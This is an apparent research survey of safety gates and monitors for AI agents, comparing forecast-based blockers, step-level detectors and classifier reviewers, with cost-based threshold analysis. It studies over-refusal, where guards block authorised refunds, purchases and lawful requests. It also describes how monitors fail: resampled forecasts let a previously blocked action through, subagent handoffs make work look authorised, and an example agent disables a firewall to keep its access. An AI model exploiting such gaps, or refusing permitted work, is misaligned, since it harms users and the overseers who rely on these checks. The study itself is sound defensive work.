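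In one task with a kettle, the agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the pour and returned advice to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation had no way to do this. When the agent proposed pouring again, nothing had changed, but the new forecast described the hazard as manageable and gave a score of 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The gate allowed the pour, and the run failed both the safety check and the task. A gate that samples a new forecast for each attempt may eventually allow an action that it correctly blocked before.

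### Recall falls beyond the next step

Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts separately by stopping recorded runs partway and asking models to predict which of the next actions would be risky. The forecasts covered up to six actions in the digital workflows and up to three in the household tasks, including the proposed action. Recall is the share of risky actions that the forecaster flags.

In several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action while overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. This is possible because most actions are safe. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a forecaster that always predicts "safe" is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero. The models also became worse at naming a rule that the run would break. This matters for a system like SafePred, whose advice depends on identifying the right problem.

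The decline wasn't uniform. Recall stayed fairly stable for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict how environments respond to agents, when it predicted the later step directly. Some household curves recovered at the third action. Simulating the steps in between didn't reliably help. With the full policy, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate at the sixth action when it simulated them, but its recall was lower.

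These measurements are stricter than necessary for a gate. Suppose an agent publishes private data at the third action and the forecaster expects it at the fourth. The forecast counts as a missed risk at the third action and a false alarm at the fourth. It would still have been a good forecast for a gate that depends only on whether a violation is coming.

Part of the decline is also unavoidable, because an agent's later choices are partly random. In the office logs, a quarter of the runs that read a customer record went on to break Rule A. A forecaster that estimated this rate correctly but had to answer yes or no would answer "no" after every read. It would be right three times out of four, but its recall would be zero. A probability of 0.25 would be more useful, because a gate could compare it with its threshold. Low recall for distant steps can therefore result from a poor forecaster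 or from requiring a yes-or-no answer about an uncertain outcome.

### What happens when the forecasts are wrong on purpose

Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts of the blocking gate to find out whether their content mattered. They replaced the explanations with unrelated text, inverted the forecasts so that "risky" became "safe" and the reverse, or replaced the forecast with the real outcome of running the action in a separate copy of the environment (a sandbox). For the Qwen agent on the digital tasks, the scores were:

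| What the gate used | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast and no gate | 76.81 | 83.63 |
| Normal forecast | 85.10 | 82.41 |
| Forecast with an unrelated explanation | 88.56 | 71.92 |
| Real outcome from the sandbox | 84.71 | 78.30 |
| Inverted forecast | 90.13 | 13.67 |

The inverted forecasts produced the highest safety score. A gate that uses them blocks any step forecast to be safe, which is most of the work. The agent completes little, so it has few chances to break a rule. With Gemini as the agent, inversion gave a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7.

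A safety score of this kind can therefore rise because the agent does less. This applies to any gate that blocks on forecasts, and one can check for it, as with ProbGuard's halting, by comparing the gate with one that shuts down a random share of runs before they start. Assume that a run with no actions scores 100 for safety and 0 for completion. To match the safety score that GLM reached with normal blocking, the random gate would have to shut down 28% of runs, and completion would fall to about 61. The same calculation for each agent gives:

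| Agent | Safety score to match | Completion with random shutdowns | Completion with forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.10 | 54 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.20 | 80 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.50 | 61 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 78.29 | 71 | 85.15 |

So normal forecasts did help the gate choose what to refuse. The inverted ones did worse than chance. A gate that refused at random and had the same safety score as Qwen with inverted forecasts would have left completion at about 36 instead of 13.67. This calculation is rough, but it separates useful refusals from inactivity, which a safety score alone can't do. A joint measure, such as the share of tasks the agent completes within the policy, is better still. By that measure, SafePred did improve results, but blocking on the household tasks helped only one of four agents.

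The test with unrelated explanations kept the forecaster's judgement of whether the action was risky and removed only the reasons, the advice and the numerical score. It is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears for Zhao and colleagues' interpretation that safety gains don't depend on what the forecast contains. The gate could still stop risky actions, but the agent no longer knew how to fix them, which would explain why completion fell from 82.41 to 71.92. The effect also depended on the agent. For Gemini, the same change lowered both safety and completion.

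The sandbox removes the forecaster's errors about what an action does. This didn't improve the safety score for Qwen or GLM, which suggests these errors were not their main problem. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.20 to 82.38, and its completion rose slightly. Violations remained in all three cases. A sandbox shows the effect of one action, but not what the agent will do with the result.

### Do trained forecasters do better?

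The forecasters in this study were mostly general models given instructions. Between June and August 2026, four teams published gates with forecasters trained for safety. Zhao and colleagues cite all four but didn't test them.

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan et al., 2026) predicts only one step ahead, which avoids the loss of recall at longer horizons but rules out earlier warnings. Its gate for phone-operating agents first screens the user's request, then describes in words what each tap would lead to and labels the result safe or unsafe. A single "unsafe" label ends the task. With one agent, a combined score for safety and usefulness rose from 0.191 to 0.596. The score includes credit for completing harmless tasks, so inactivity alone shouldn't produce this gain, but it doesn't show how much ordinary work the gate stopped.

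The training data give some reason for concern. In one example, the user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt, and the agent presses the checkout button. This step is labelled "unsafe" because the payment was supposedly unauthorised. A forecaster that learned to label steps this way would block a purchase the user had asked for.

To avoid the computation needed to write out forecasts, *DreamGuard* (2026) keeps a compact numerical summary of the run and predicts how each proposed action would change it. It uses that prediction to estimate the immediate hazard and the risk of the whole prefix. Updating the summary should take much less computation than writing a page of text, but the summary alone doesn't give the agent a reason for a block or an alternative action.

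SafeMCP (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid refusals by hiding dangerous tools before the agent chooses one. It runs on the server that supplies the tools. In one example, an agent with administrator rights would switch off a firewall to keep its access. If the tool for switching it off is hidden, the agent opens only the ports it needs.

SafeMCP's formal goal is close to the adversarial reading of a doomed prefix. Wang and colleagues call a state unsafe if it is a catastrophic failure or if every available action leads to an unsafe state with certainty. (They define the unsafe states as the largest such set, but that would include every state, so they presumably mean the smallest.) The ideal gate removes every action with any chance of leading to an unsafe state. In practice, a trained language model predicts which actions those are, so the formal guarantee doesn't hold.

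On AgentHarm, which pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones, SafeMCP refused 1% of the harmless requests when GPT-4o was the agent. The average score on harmless tasks fell only from 0.79 to 0.76, while the score for carrying out harmful tasks fell from 0.51 to 0.17. Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, cut the harmful score to 0.02 but refused 31% of the harmless requests. SafeMCP's trade-off was less favourable on ToolEmu, which tests for accidental harm. It raised the safety rate of a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent from 63% to 94% but lowered the share of tasks the agent completed usefully from 54% to 42%.

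SafeMCP trained with tools from both of these benchmarks, though with different instructions. On Agent-SafetyBench, which it hadn't trained on, the average safety score rose from 31.2% to 77.6%. Wang and colleagues give no completion figure for that test, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the agent doing less.

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that forecasts can help. Its model, Vanguard, writes a short summary of what the agent will probably do, then labels the run "safe", "potentially unsafe" or "unsafe". The gate blocks only when the label is "unsafe", which amounts to a high threshold. Training rewarded summaries for matching what really happened and for leading to the right label.

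| Benchmark | Attacks or unsafe runs without a guard | With Vanguard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 16.6% | 5.4% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 29.3% | 6.8% |
| AgentLAB | 28.8% | 8.8% |
| LPS-Bench | 84.2% | 7.5% |

The agent completed 66 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks with Vanguard, the same number as without a guard. The other three rows have no matching figure for harmless tasks, including the last row, where the improvement is largest.

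Xiong and colleagues also tested Vanguard without the forecast, having it label runs without first writing a summary. The agent then completed 54 of the 97 harmless tasks, and the average attack success over three of the benchmarks rose from 7.2% to 12.3%. This comparison is a little unfair, because Vanguard had learned to rely on its summaries. But a version trained without forecasting did even worse, with 51 tasks completed and an average of 14.9%. When the researchers gave Vanguard a summary of what actually happened next, the average fell to 5.2%. The forecasts therefore achieved more than two thirds of the improvement possible with a perfect summary.

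In Vanguard, the content of the forecast improves both safety and completion, so the weak results of general models needn't apply to a forecaster trained together with the judge that uses it. The other details agree with Zhao and colleagues. A version trained only to match the real future completed just 34 of the 97 harmless tasks, so a forecast can resemble the truth and still be of little use for a decision. Another version, trained with more weight on reaching the right label, had the lowest average attack success, 3.4%, but completed only 45 tasks. The team trained each version once, so small differences between versions mean little.

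Vanguard also judged runs well only when it could read much of them. Xiong and colleagues limited how much of each run it could read. On LPS-Bench, where the danger lies in the consequences of a long plan, 49.8% of runs still ended badly when Vanguard could read only the first quarter. The figure fell to 27.9% with half the run, 15.1% with three quarters, and 7.5% with the whole run.

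## How much benign work is blocked: rare violations, long runs and early alarms

Benchmarks for gates usually contain a far higher share of violations than ordinary work does. If one office run in a thousand breaks a rule, a gate that wrongly blocks even a small share of benign runs can make many more false blocks than correct ones.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measured such error rates for agents that write and run code. The most accurate detector was a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which judged each proposed step. It raised an alarm in 95.4% of "rogue" runs, where the agent did something harmful outside its task, such as sending secret keys to an outside server. It also raised an alarm in 5.6% of clean runs.

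### Few alarms are right when violations are rare

Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the share of violating runs that the detector flags, and *f* the share of benign runs that it flags. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is right is

*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose a gate stops every run in which the judge raises an alarm. With *r* = 0.954 and *f* = 0.056, 10,000 runs come out as follows.

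| Base rate | Violating runs | Violating runs stopped | Benign runs stopped | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1% | 810 | 773 | 515 | 60% |
| 1% | 100 | 95 | 554 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 or 10 | 559 | 1.7% |

The number of benign runs the gate stops hardly changes from row to row, but it prevents far fewer violations toward the bottom of the table. The ratio rises from about two benign runs stopped for every three violating ones in the top row to nearly 60 for every violating one in the bottom row.

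The 8.1% rate is the share of rogue runs in StepShield's main test set. Felicia and colleagues call it conservative because agents fail more often on other benchmarks. But researchers build those benchmarks to provoke failures, so a company whose agents do routine work may be closer to the bottom row.

For half of the alarms to be right at a base rate of 0.1%, the judge could flag only about one benign run in a thousand. The test was too small to establish a rate that low. The 5.6% comes from six false alarms in 108 clean runs, and even if there had been none, the true rate could be nearly 3%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a more conservative judge, caught 88% of the rogue runs and flagged one clean run. At a base rate of 1%, half of its alarms would be right, compared with 15% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the o4-mini estimate depends on that single false alarm.

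On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the GPT-4.1-mini judge did much worse. It caught about 62% of the rogue runs and flagged 36.4% of the clean ones, so only 13% of its alarms would be right even at a base rate of 8.1%. Felicia and colleagues prefer the smaller set because its runs come from incidents they hadn't used to develop the detectors. They say the larger set made clean runs too easy for a pattern-based detector and too hard for the judge. The first claim is plausible, but it isn't clear why familiar incidents should make clean runs harder to judge. The figure of 5.6% may therefore be optimistic.

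### A small error rate per step adds up over a run

A gate checks every step, so a long run gives it more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it falsely blocks 0.5% of benign steps, its errors are independent, and the first block ends the run. It then stops about 39% of benign 100-step runs (1 − 0.995^100) and more than 99% of benign 1,000-step runs. To stop only 1% of benign 100-step runs, it could falsely block about one benign step in 10,000.

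The StepShield judge's false-alarm rate per step was close to 0.5%. Runs in that dataset average about 13 steps, so if steps are independent, the judge's false-alarm rate of 5.6% per run corresponds to about 0.45% per step. At that rate, the judge would stop more than a third of benign 100-step runs.

Errors are rarely independent, however. At an error rate of 0.5%, a 100-step run averages half a false block, counting every step that the gate would refuse. If no run contains more than one false block, 50% of runs are affected. If each affected run contains five, the share falls to 10%. If the gate refuses either every step of a run or none, it falls to 0.5%.

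False alarms are likely to be grouped because a gate usually makes the same mistake for the same reason. A gate that tends to block payments to new recipients will stop someone who pays new suppliers all day, but never someone who writes reports. Fewer runs are lost than a calculation that assumes independent mistakes predicts, but the same people keep losing them, and retrying doesn't help.

### Four detectors on pairs of rogue and clean runs

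StepShield measures when an alarm comes as well as whether it comes. Felicia and colleagues collected 127 incident patterns from their own experience with deployed agents and from public databases. For each pattern, they had language models write pairs of runs on the same task. The agent completes the task faithfully in the clean run and does something harmful at a chosen step in the rogue run. Annotators checked which step was the first harmful one.

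They replayed 108 such pairs one step at a time and recorded only the first alarm in each run. Three measures describe its timing:

- The early intervention rate is the share of flagged rogue runs in which the alarm came at the first bad step or up to three steps later.
- The intervention gap is the average number of steps from the first bad step to the alarm. A negative gap means that the alarm came earlier.
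- "Tokens saved" is the share of the text from the first bad step onward that a stop at the alarm would keep from running. It leaves out alarms that came before the first bad step.

StaticGuard searches each step for 847 suspicious text patterns. ConstraintGuard checks 23 kinds of rule, such as a ban on writing files outside a given folder. LLMJudge is the GPT-4.1-mini judge. HybridGuard runs StaticGuard first and calls the judge only when StaticGuard's result is uncertain.

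| Detector | Rogue runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Gap in steps | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticGuard | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | −5.0 | 78.9% |
| ConstraintGuard | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% | −5.3 | – |
| LLMJudge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | −0.4 | 91.2% |
| HybridGuard | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | −2.7 | 87.5% |

StaticGuard flagged 93 rogue runs and 84 clean ones, a difference small enough to be chance, so the first column alone makes it look better than it is. Its timing was no better than picking a step at random, which would give an early intervention rate of 24%. ConstraintGuard flagged one more clean run than rogue runs. StaticGuard's 78.9% for tokens saved also overstates its performance, because it covers only the minority of alarms that didn't come too early.

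The early intervention rate is a suitable measure when a person watches the agent and can stop it within a few steps. A gate needs to refuse the bad step itself, since a leak may be complete after one action. The judge usually managed this on the small set, where its median gap was zero. On the larger set, 59% of its detections met the three-step limit, but only 34% met a one-step limit. The early intervention rate was also lower for longer runs, falling from 71% for runs of three to eight steps to 47% for runs of 15 to 20.

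Recording only the first alarm is right for a gate that ends the run, because nothing happens afterwards. It can underrate a gate that refuses one step and lets the agent continue. StaticGuard might have raised a second alarm at the right step, and StepShield would not have counted it.

### Is an alarm before the first bad step a forecast?

StaticGuard's first alarm came, on average, five steps before anything bad happened. Felicia and colleagues treat such alarms as mistakes and give them no credit, so their benchmark, StepShield, cannot count a correct early warning as a success. Yet a risk-based gate is supposed to act before the violation. If the office agent reads a customer record and later emails it outside, a gate that flagged the reading would score zero for timeliness. So would all of ProbGuard's advance warnings in the driving tests.

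As in those driving tests, though, an early alarm may be one that sounds on most runs. To check, we can compare the steps before the first bad one in each rogue run with the same number of steps in its clean twin. Let *p* be the share of rogue runs with an alarm in that stretch and *q* the share of clean twins. If *p* and *q* are equal, the alarm doesn't help predict a violation. If *p* is larger, an early alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by *p*/*q*. At a base rate of 1%, an alarm that is twice as common before violations raises the probability to only about 2%, so even an alarm that does predict violations may be far too weak to justify a refusal.

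StepShield's published totals allow only a rough version of this test because they don't show when the alarms on clean runs occurred. StaticGuard raised an early alarm on more than 70 of the 108 rogue runs, and an alarm at any point on 84 clean runs. For the judge, the corresponding counts were about 7 and 6. Neither comparison gives much evidence that early alarms predict violations, and the judge raised too few of them to support a conclusion.

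The pairs also have a weakness that more complete data wouldn't fix. Twins differ even before the first bad step, because a model wrote each rogue run to go wrong at a step fixed in advance. It may have included suspicious preparations that a real agent, hijacked by a web page halfway through, would not make. A difference between *p* and *q* could therefore reflect how the runs were written. But if twins were identical up to the first bad step, the test could never find a forecast, because any detector that judged only those steps, and always judged the same text the same way, would treat both alike.

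A more direct test would restart a real agent many times from the step where the alarm sounded, in a sandbox with no gate, and count how often it goes on to violate the policy. If it does so in 30% of the restarts, compared with 2% for similar tasks without an alarm, the alarm is a useful forecast, but stopping every such run would still cause a false block 70% of the time.

### Delays and lost tasks

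The user's task can still succeed after a refusal, because the agent may add a missing step and try again, or find another way. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts these outcomes separately for customer service at a simulated shop. In some conversations, a manipulative customer tries to get something the policy forbids, and in others, a customer asks for something similar that the policy allows, such as a refund to a gift card already on the account.

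They compared two guards on actions that change the shop's records. Tool-Guard applies fixed checks to the proposed action, the database and earlier tool results, but doesn't use the conversation. Policy-Guard is a language model that receives the conversation, the policy and a checklist. Both explain each refusal to the agent so that it can continue. Across six assistants and 1,242 benign conversations, the guards intervened as follows.

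| Outcome | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Benign conversations with a refusal | 32 (2.6%) | 307 (24.7%) |
| Refused calls that were unauthorised | 32 | 52 |
| Refused calls that were authorised and passed later | 0 | 175 |
| Refused calls that were authorised and never passed | 0 | 147 |

Unauthorised calls occur in benign conversations because the agent can make mistakes, such as using the wrong kind of refund. Stopping these calls with Tool-Guard raised the average success rate on benign tasks from 92.7% to 95.6%.

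Policy-Guard's 175 delayed calls are hard to classify. Hashemi Rad and colleagues counted a call as authorised if it used the right tool with the right details, regardless of when the agent made it. The guard often held such a call until the agent had completed a step such as asking the customer to confirm. Where the policy requires confirmation first, the refusal was correct and only added an extra exchange.

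The 147 calls that never passed caused the harm. They occurred in 101 conversations, 100 of which failed. In one of these, the shop had already approved a refund without a return, which under the policy proves that staff have reviewed the claim. The assistant found the approval and got the customer's consent. Policy-Guard still blocked the call three times because it required separate proof of the review, and the assistant handed the customer to a human. The benchmark counts every such handover on a benign task as a failure, though for some of these tasks the only effect would have been that a person handled them later.

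Without a guard, 91 benign conversations failed, and with Policy-Guard 174 did. The calls that never passed account for more than the whole increase.

The share of conversations with a refusal is a poor guide to these losses. For one assistant, Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers also tried Policy-Guard without its checklist. The share of benign conversations with a refusal fell by about two thirds, from 15.5% to 4.8%, but the number in which an authorised call never passed fell only from 17 to 9, so removing the checklist had mostly prevented refusals that only delayed a call.

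The comparison favours Tool-Guard because the team had confirmed before the experiment that its rules blocked none of the correct actions for these tasks. Tool-Guard was therefore almost certain to make no false blocks. A company can't run that check on requests it hasn't anticipated. Tool-Guard also can't stop a violation that only the conversation reveals, such as sending a password link to an inbox the customer has lost access to.

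Policy-Guard stopped slightly more violations than Tool-Guard. In the manipulative conversations, an assistant used a forbidden tool or made an unauthorised change 17.3% of the time without a guard, 8.4% with Tool-Guard and 6.6% with Policy-Guard. If 1 in 100 customers is manipulative, choosing Policy-Guard over Tool-Guard would prevent about two more violations in 10,000 conversations. It would also cause about 960 more benign tasks to fail, because success on those tasks would drop from 95.6% to 85.9%.

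### Combining two checks

Whether adding a second reviewer reduces errors depends on which reviewer can overrule the other. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 1,215 access requests with known correct answers, 767 of them lawful. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. A second, GPT-OSS Safeguard, wrongly refused 174. Requiring approval from both models removed the single wrong approval but caused another 171 lawful requests to be refused.

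Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses the opposite arrangement in its "auto mode", where a classifier replaces the user's approval of risky actions. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reviews only the flagged actions and can clear them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the first stage alone blocks 8.5% of benign actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, the classifier blocks 0.4% of benign actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones. A reviewer that can only clear actions reduces false blocks but misses more violations, and one that can only refuse actions has the opposite effect. HybridGuard did badly in StepShield because its crude first stage could raise an alarm without consulting the judge.

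Some refusals come from formatting errors rather than the reviewer's judgement. Jing and colleagues asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to review requests and answer in a structured format, and blocked the action whenever they couldn't parse its answer. In one run, only 10 of 80 lawful requests went through. When they forced the output into a valid format, 71 went through. Neither version allowed any of the 80 forbidden requests, so testing only those would not have revealed the problem.

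### Error rates of classifiers in use

Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents. If errors were independent, a session with 100 such actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false block. Auto mode makes false blocks tolerable by returning the refusal to the agent, which can try a safer route. It stops the agent only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

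Whether this works depends on how errors cluster. If errors were independent, three false blocks in a row would almost never happen. But if the agent's next attempt after each false block had a 50% chance of being falsely blocked too, roughly one 100-action session in ten would reach three in a row and stop. Anthropic writes that the agent "usually finds an alternative path" but doesn't report how many sessions false blocks ended.

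*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto contained a refusal. This figure includes correct refusals, so the share of sessions with a false block must be lower.

The 17% miss rate is less certain because it comes from only 52 dangerous actions, all from real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

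*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on harder tasks that deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. According to the counts in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode blocked 27 of 142 actions that went beyond the user's permission (19.0%) and 22 of 111 that didn't (19.8%), so on these tasks a block gave no indication of whether the action was allowed. Part of the reason is that many actions never reached the classifier, which by default doesn't check edits to files inside the project. Of the 160 actions that did reach it, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the forbidden ones and 31.9% of the permitted ones. These tasks are much more ambiguous than normal work, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's rates, but they show that a low average rate can hide near-random decisions where permission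 is unclear.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer for actions that would leave its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside the company with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent continued by a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

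Those seven refusals are 0.07% of all actions but about 1% of the reviewed ones, so published rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator. Seven is also an upper limit on false blocks, since some of the refusals may have been correct. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases to measure missed violations. The reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes and 99.3% of those caused by planted instructions for running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data.

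By August 2026, Anthropic had evidence that its auto mode classifier catches far more dangerous commands than people do. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests, but auto mode's rate stayed flat. In separate tests with synthetic attacks, changes to the classifier cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%. Anthropic published no new false-block rate with these results, so it is unknown whether the changes also block more benign work.

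## Setting the threshold from costs, later checks and reversibility

The right threshold for a gate depends on its error rates, how much harm each error does, and whether a later check can still stop the violation.

### A threshold from four numbers

Let *p* be the probability that the run ends in an attempted violation if the gate allows the step. Let *H* be the harm of a violation, *C* the cost of stopping a benign run, and *d* the probability that a later check stops the attempt in time. On average, allowing the step costs *p*(1 − *d*)*H* and refusing it costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Refusing is cheaper when

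*p* > *C* / (*C* + (1 − *d*)*H*).

The right-hand side is the threshold. The risk estimated from the logs after the office agent reads a customer record is *p* = 0.25. Suppose stopping a benign run costs 1 unit and a leak costs 20. If nothing checks the agent afterwards, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05. On average, allowing the read costs 5 units and refusing it costs 0.75, so the gate should refuse.

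Adding a check on outgoing messages that catches 95% of leaks raises the threshold to 0.5 and lowers the expected cost of allowing the read to 0.25. The gate should then allow the read, even though the agent is as likely as before to attempt a leak. With these costs, the decision changes once the check catches more than 85% of attempts.

The threshold therefore depends heavily on how good the later check is. If the check catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands, the share that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment, the threshold is 0.055, hardly higher than with no check. If it catches 89%, as the auto mode classifier does, the threshold is 0.31.

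This method long predates AI agents. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a recognition system that may decline to classify an input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which an error costs 1, declining costs *c*, and the system should decline whenever the most likely answer has a probability of at most 1 − *c*. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the threshold for any decision between two options from the costs of its four possible outcomes. The formula above is the special case in which correct decisions cost nothing.

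In Elkan's example, a bank approves or refuses card payments. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a payment earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it isn't. The bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%, even though most of the payments it refuses will be legitimate. A gate likewise needs different thresholds for different actions, because leaking one address does less harm than leaking a customer database.

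Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A designer might count a leak as a loss of 20 when the gate allows the step, and also count preventing that leak as a gain of 20 when the gate blocks the step. This counts the leak twice and lowers the threshold from 1/21 to 1/41.

### Sound blocking when waiting costs nothing

As *d* approaches 1, so does the threshold. With *C* = 1 and *H* = 20, the threshold is 0.83 if a later check catches 99% of attempts and 0.98 if it catches 99.9%. In the limit, the gate should do what sound blocking does and refuse a step only if a violation is certain and no later check can prevent it.

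*d* can drop suddenly during a run. If the gate recognises every outside message, *d* is 1 after the agent reads a record, because the gate can still refuse the message. *d* falls to 0 when the agent proposes the message, because nothing can recall the message once it is sent. A sound gate allows the read and refuses the message, which is also the policy with the lowest cost here. For a doomed prefix, *p* is 1 and *d* is 0, so the gate should refuse regardless of the costs.

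A perfect later check isn't quite enough to justify waiting, because a late stop can leave a mess. For example, an agent may have promised a customer a refund that the gate then refuses. If cleaning up after a late stop costs *K*, the threshold becomes

*C* / (*C* + (1 − *d*)*H* + *dK*).

With *K* = 3 and a 95% check, the threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.21, so the gate should refuse the read after all. A perfect later check would raise the threshold only to 0.25. Sound blocking therefore minimizes expected loss only if later checks are reliable and late stops do no damage.

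### What makes waiting costly

Waiting is most dangerous when the next step can't be undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for a true undo in *Can You Undo It?* Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent's side must be able to restore it without another person's help, and nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the change. A message to an outsider fails the last condition even if the sender deletes it later.

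Undoing an agent's step can also destroy other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and somebody else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the later change every time. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later change.

But a gate shouldn't necessarily block an action just because it can't be undone. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that blocks changes to records unless it can find a series of steps that would reverse them. They tested it with six models in three areas of customer service, and average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and area. In retail, the score of one of the stronger models, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate had mostly blocked returns and exchanges, which are hard to reverse but often what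 the customer wants. POLAR's rule is based on how hard an action is to reverse, which bears on *H*, and doesn't use *p*.

Harm can also build up before the agent breaks any rule. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues describe a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. After nine minutes it has broken no rule, but the pot may already have boiled dry. Halting the robot on the front porch would leave the stove on, so the gate would have to send the robot back or switch off the stove remotely. Refusing a step is also too late to stop a message already queued for sending or a software rollout that completes by itself.

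In other cases, a later check still covers the violating step but can no longer detect the violation. Claude Code can pass part of a job to a subagent, a second agent that works on its own. The main agent's instruction appears where a user's request would normally be, so the work looks fully authorised to a check inside the subagent. Anthropic therefore also runs its classifier when the main agent hands over the task, while the classifier can still compare the task with what the user asked for.

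### The last step at which a refusal works

The last effective step is the latest one at which a refusal still prevents the harm. If waiting until then has no downside, a gate should decide there, because it will have all the information it had earlier and probably more. On average, a later decision that uses this information well can't be worse than an earlier one.

In the office example, refusing every read costs 0.75 units per read. Suppose the gate instead checks outgoing messages, missing 5% of leaks and wrongly stopping 5% of benign runs. The missed leaks then cost 0.25 units per read and the false blocks about 0.04, for a total of about 0.29.

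The last effective step depends on what the gate can control. For Rule A, it is the outside message. For an agent that exports a copy, it is the later legal hold if only the agent can place holds. If the legal department can place them too, it is the export itself.

Waghmare and Sufi's session guard applies this idea to information leaks. Once an agent has read any data, the guard requires approval for every call that could send data outside, unless all the destinations are on an approved list. They replayed 29 recorded attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The guard would have stopped that action in all 29, while a simpler gate that only distinguished reading from writing would have stopped it in 18. The guard would have caught the other 11 because it treats a web request as a possible leak. Across 1,209 benign runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, nine more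 than the simpler gate.

In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to time its responses in this way. For each unsafe run, they marked the first visible sign of risk, the step that breaks the policy and the last step at which intervening would still prevent the harm. Training rewards the monitor for letting the agent continue before the first sign. Between that sign and the violation, the monitor gets a higher reward for asking for clarification than for stopping the agent. At the last step where intervening would still work, it is rewarded only for stopping the agent.

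These points are hard to identify in open-ended work. A language model supplied the labels for StepSafe, and people may not do much better. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three trained annotators using the same rubric agreed only slightly more often than chance on when someone should intervene in an agent's run. Annotators could also disagree about whether a refusal would still prevent the harm, though that is a more factual question.

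A company can sometimes avoid the problem by delaying the point after which a violation can no longer be stopped. For example, if the mail server holds outgoing messages for ten minutes, a second check has time to stop a leak. *Revisable by Design* (2026) recommends postponing irreversible steps, because no improvement to the model or its prompt can undo their effects once they have run.

### If the estimates are wrong by a factor of ten

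Estimates of *H* and *d* may be poor, so the table shows the threshold for *C* = 1 when the harm and the later check's miss rate, 1 − *d*, are each a tenth or ten times their values in the office example.

| Harm of a violation | Later check misses 0.5% | Misses 5% | Misses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The objection is strong for steps of intermediate risk. At *p* = 0.25, the gate should allow the read in six of the nine cells and refuse it in the other three. A tenfold error in either number can reverse the decision. Steps with a risk below about 0.01 or above 0.99 get the same decision in every cell.

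However, the company doesn't need to know both numbers precisely. At *p* = 0.25, it only has to judge whether (1 − *d*)*H*, the harm expected to get past the later check, is more than three times the cost of a false block. It can measure *d* by sending staged violations to the later check. The harm is harder to measure, especially if the worst outcomes have never happened.

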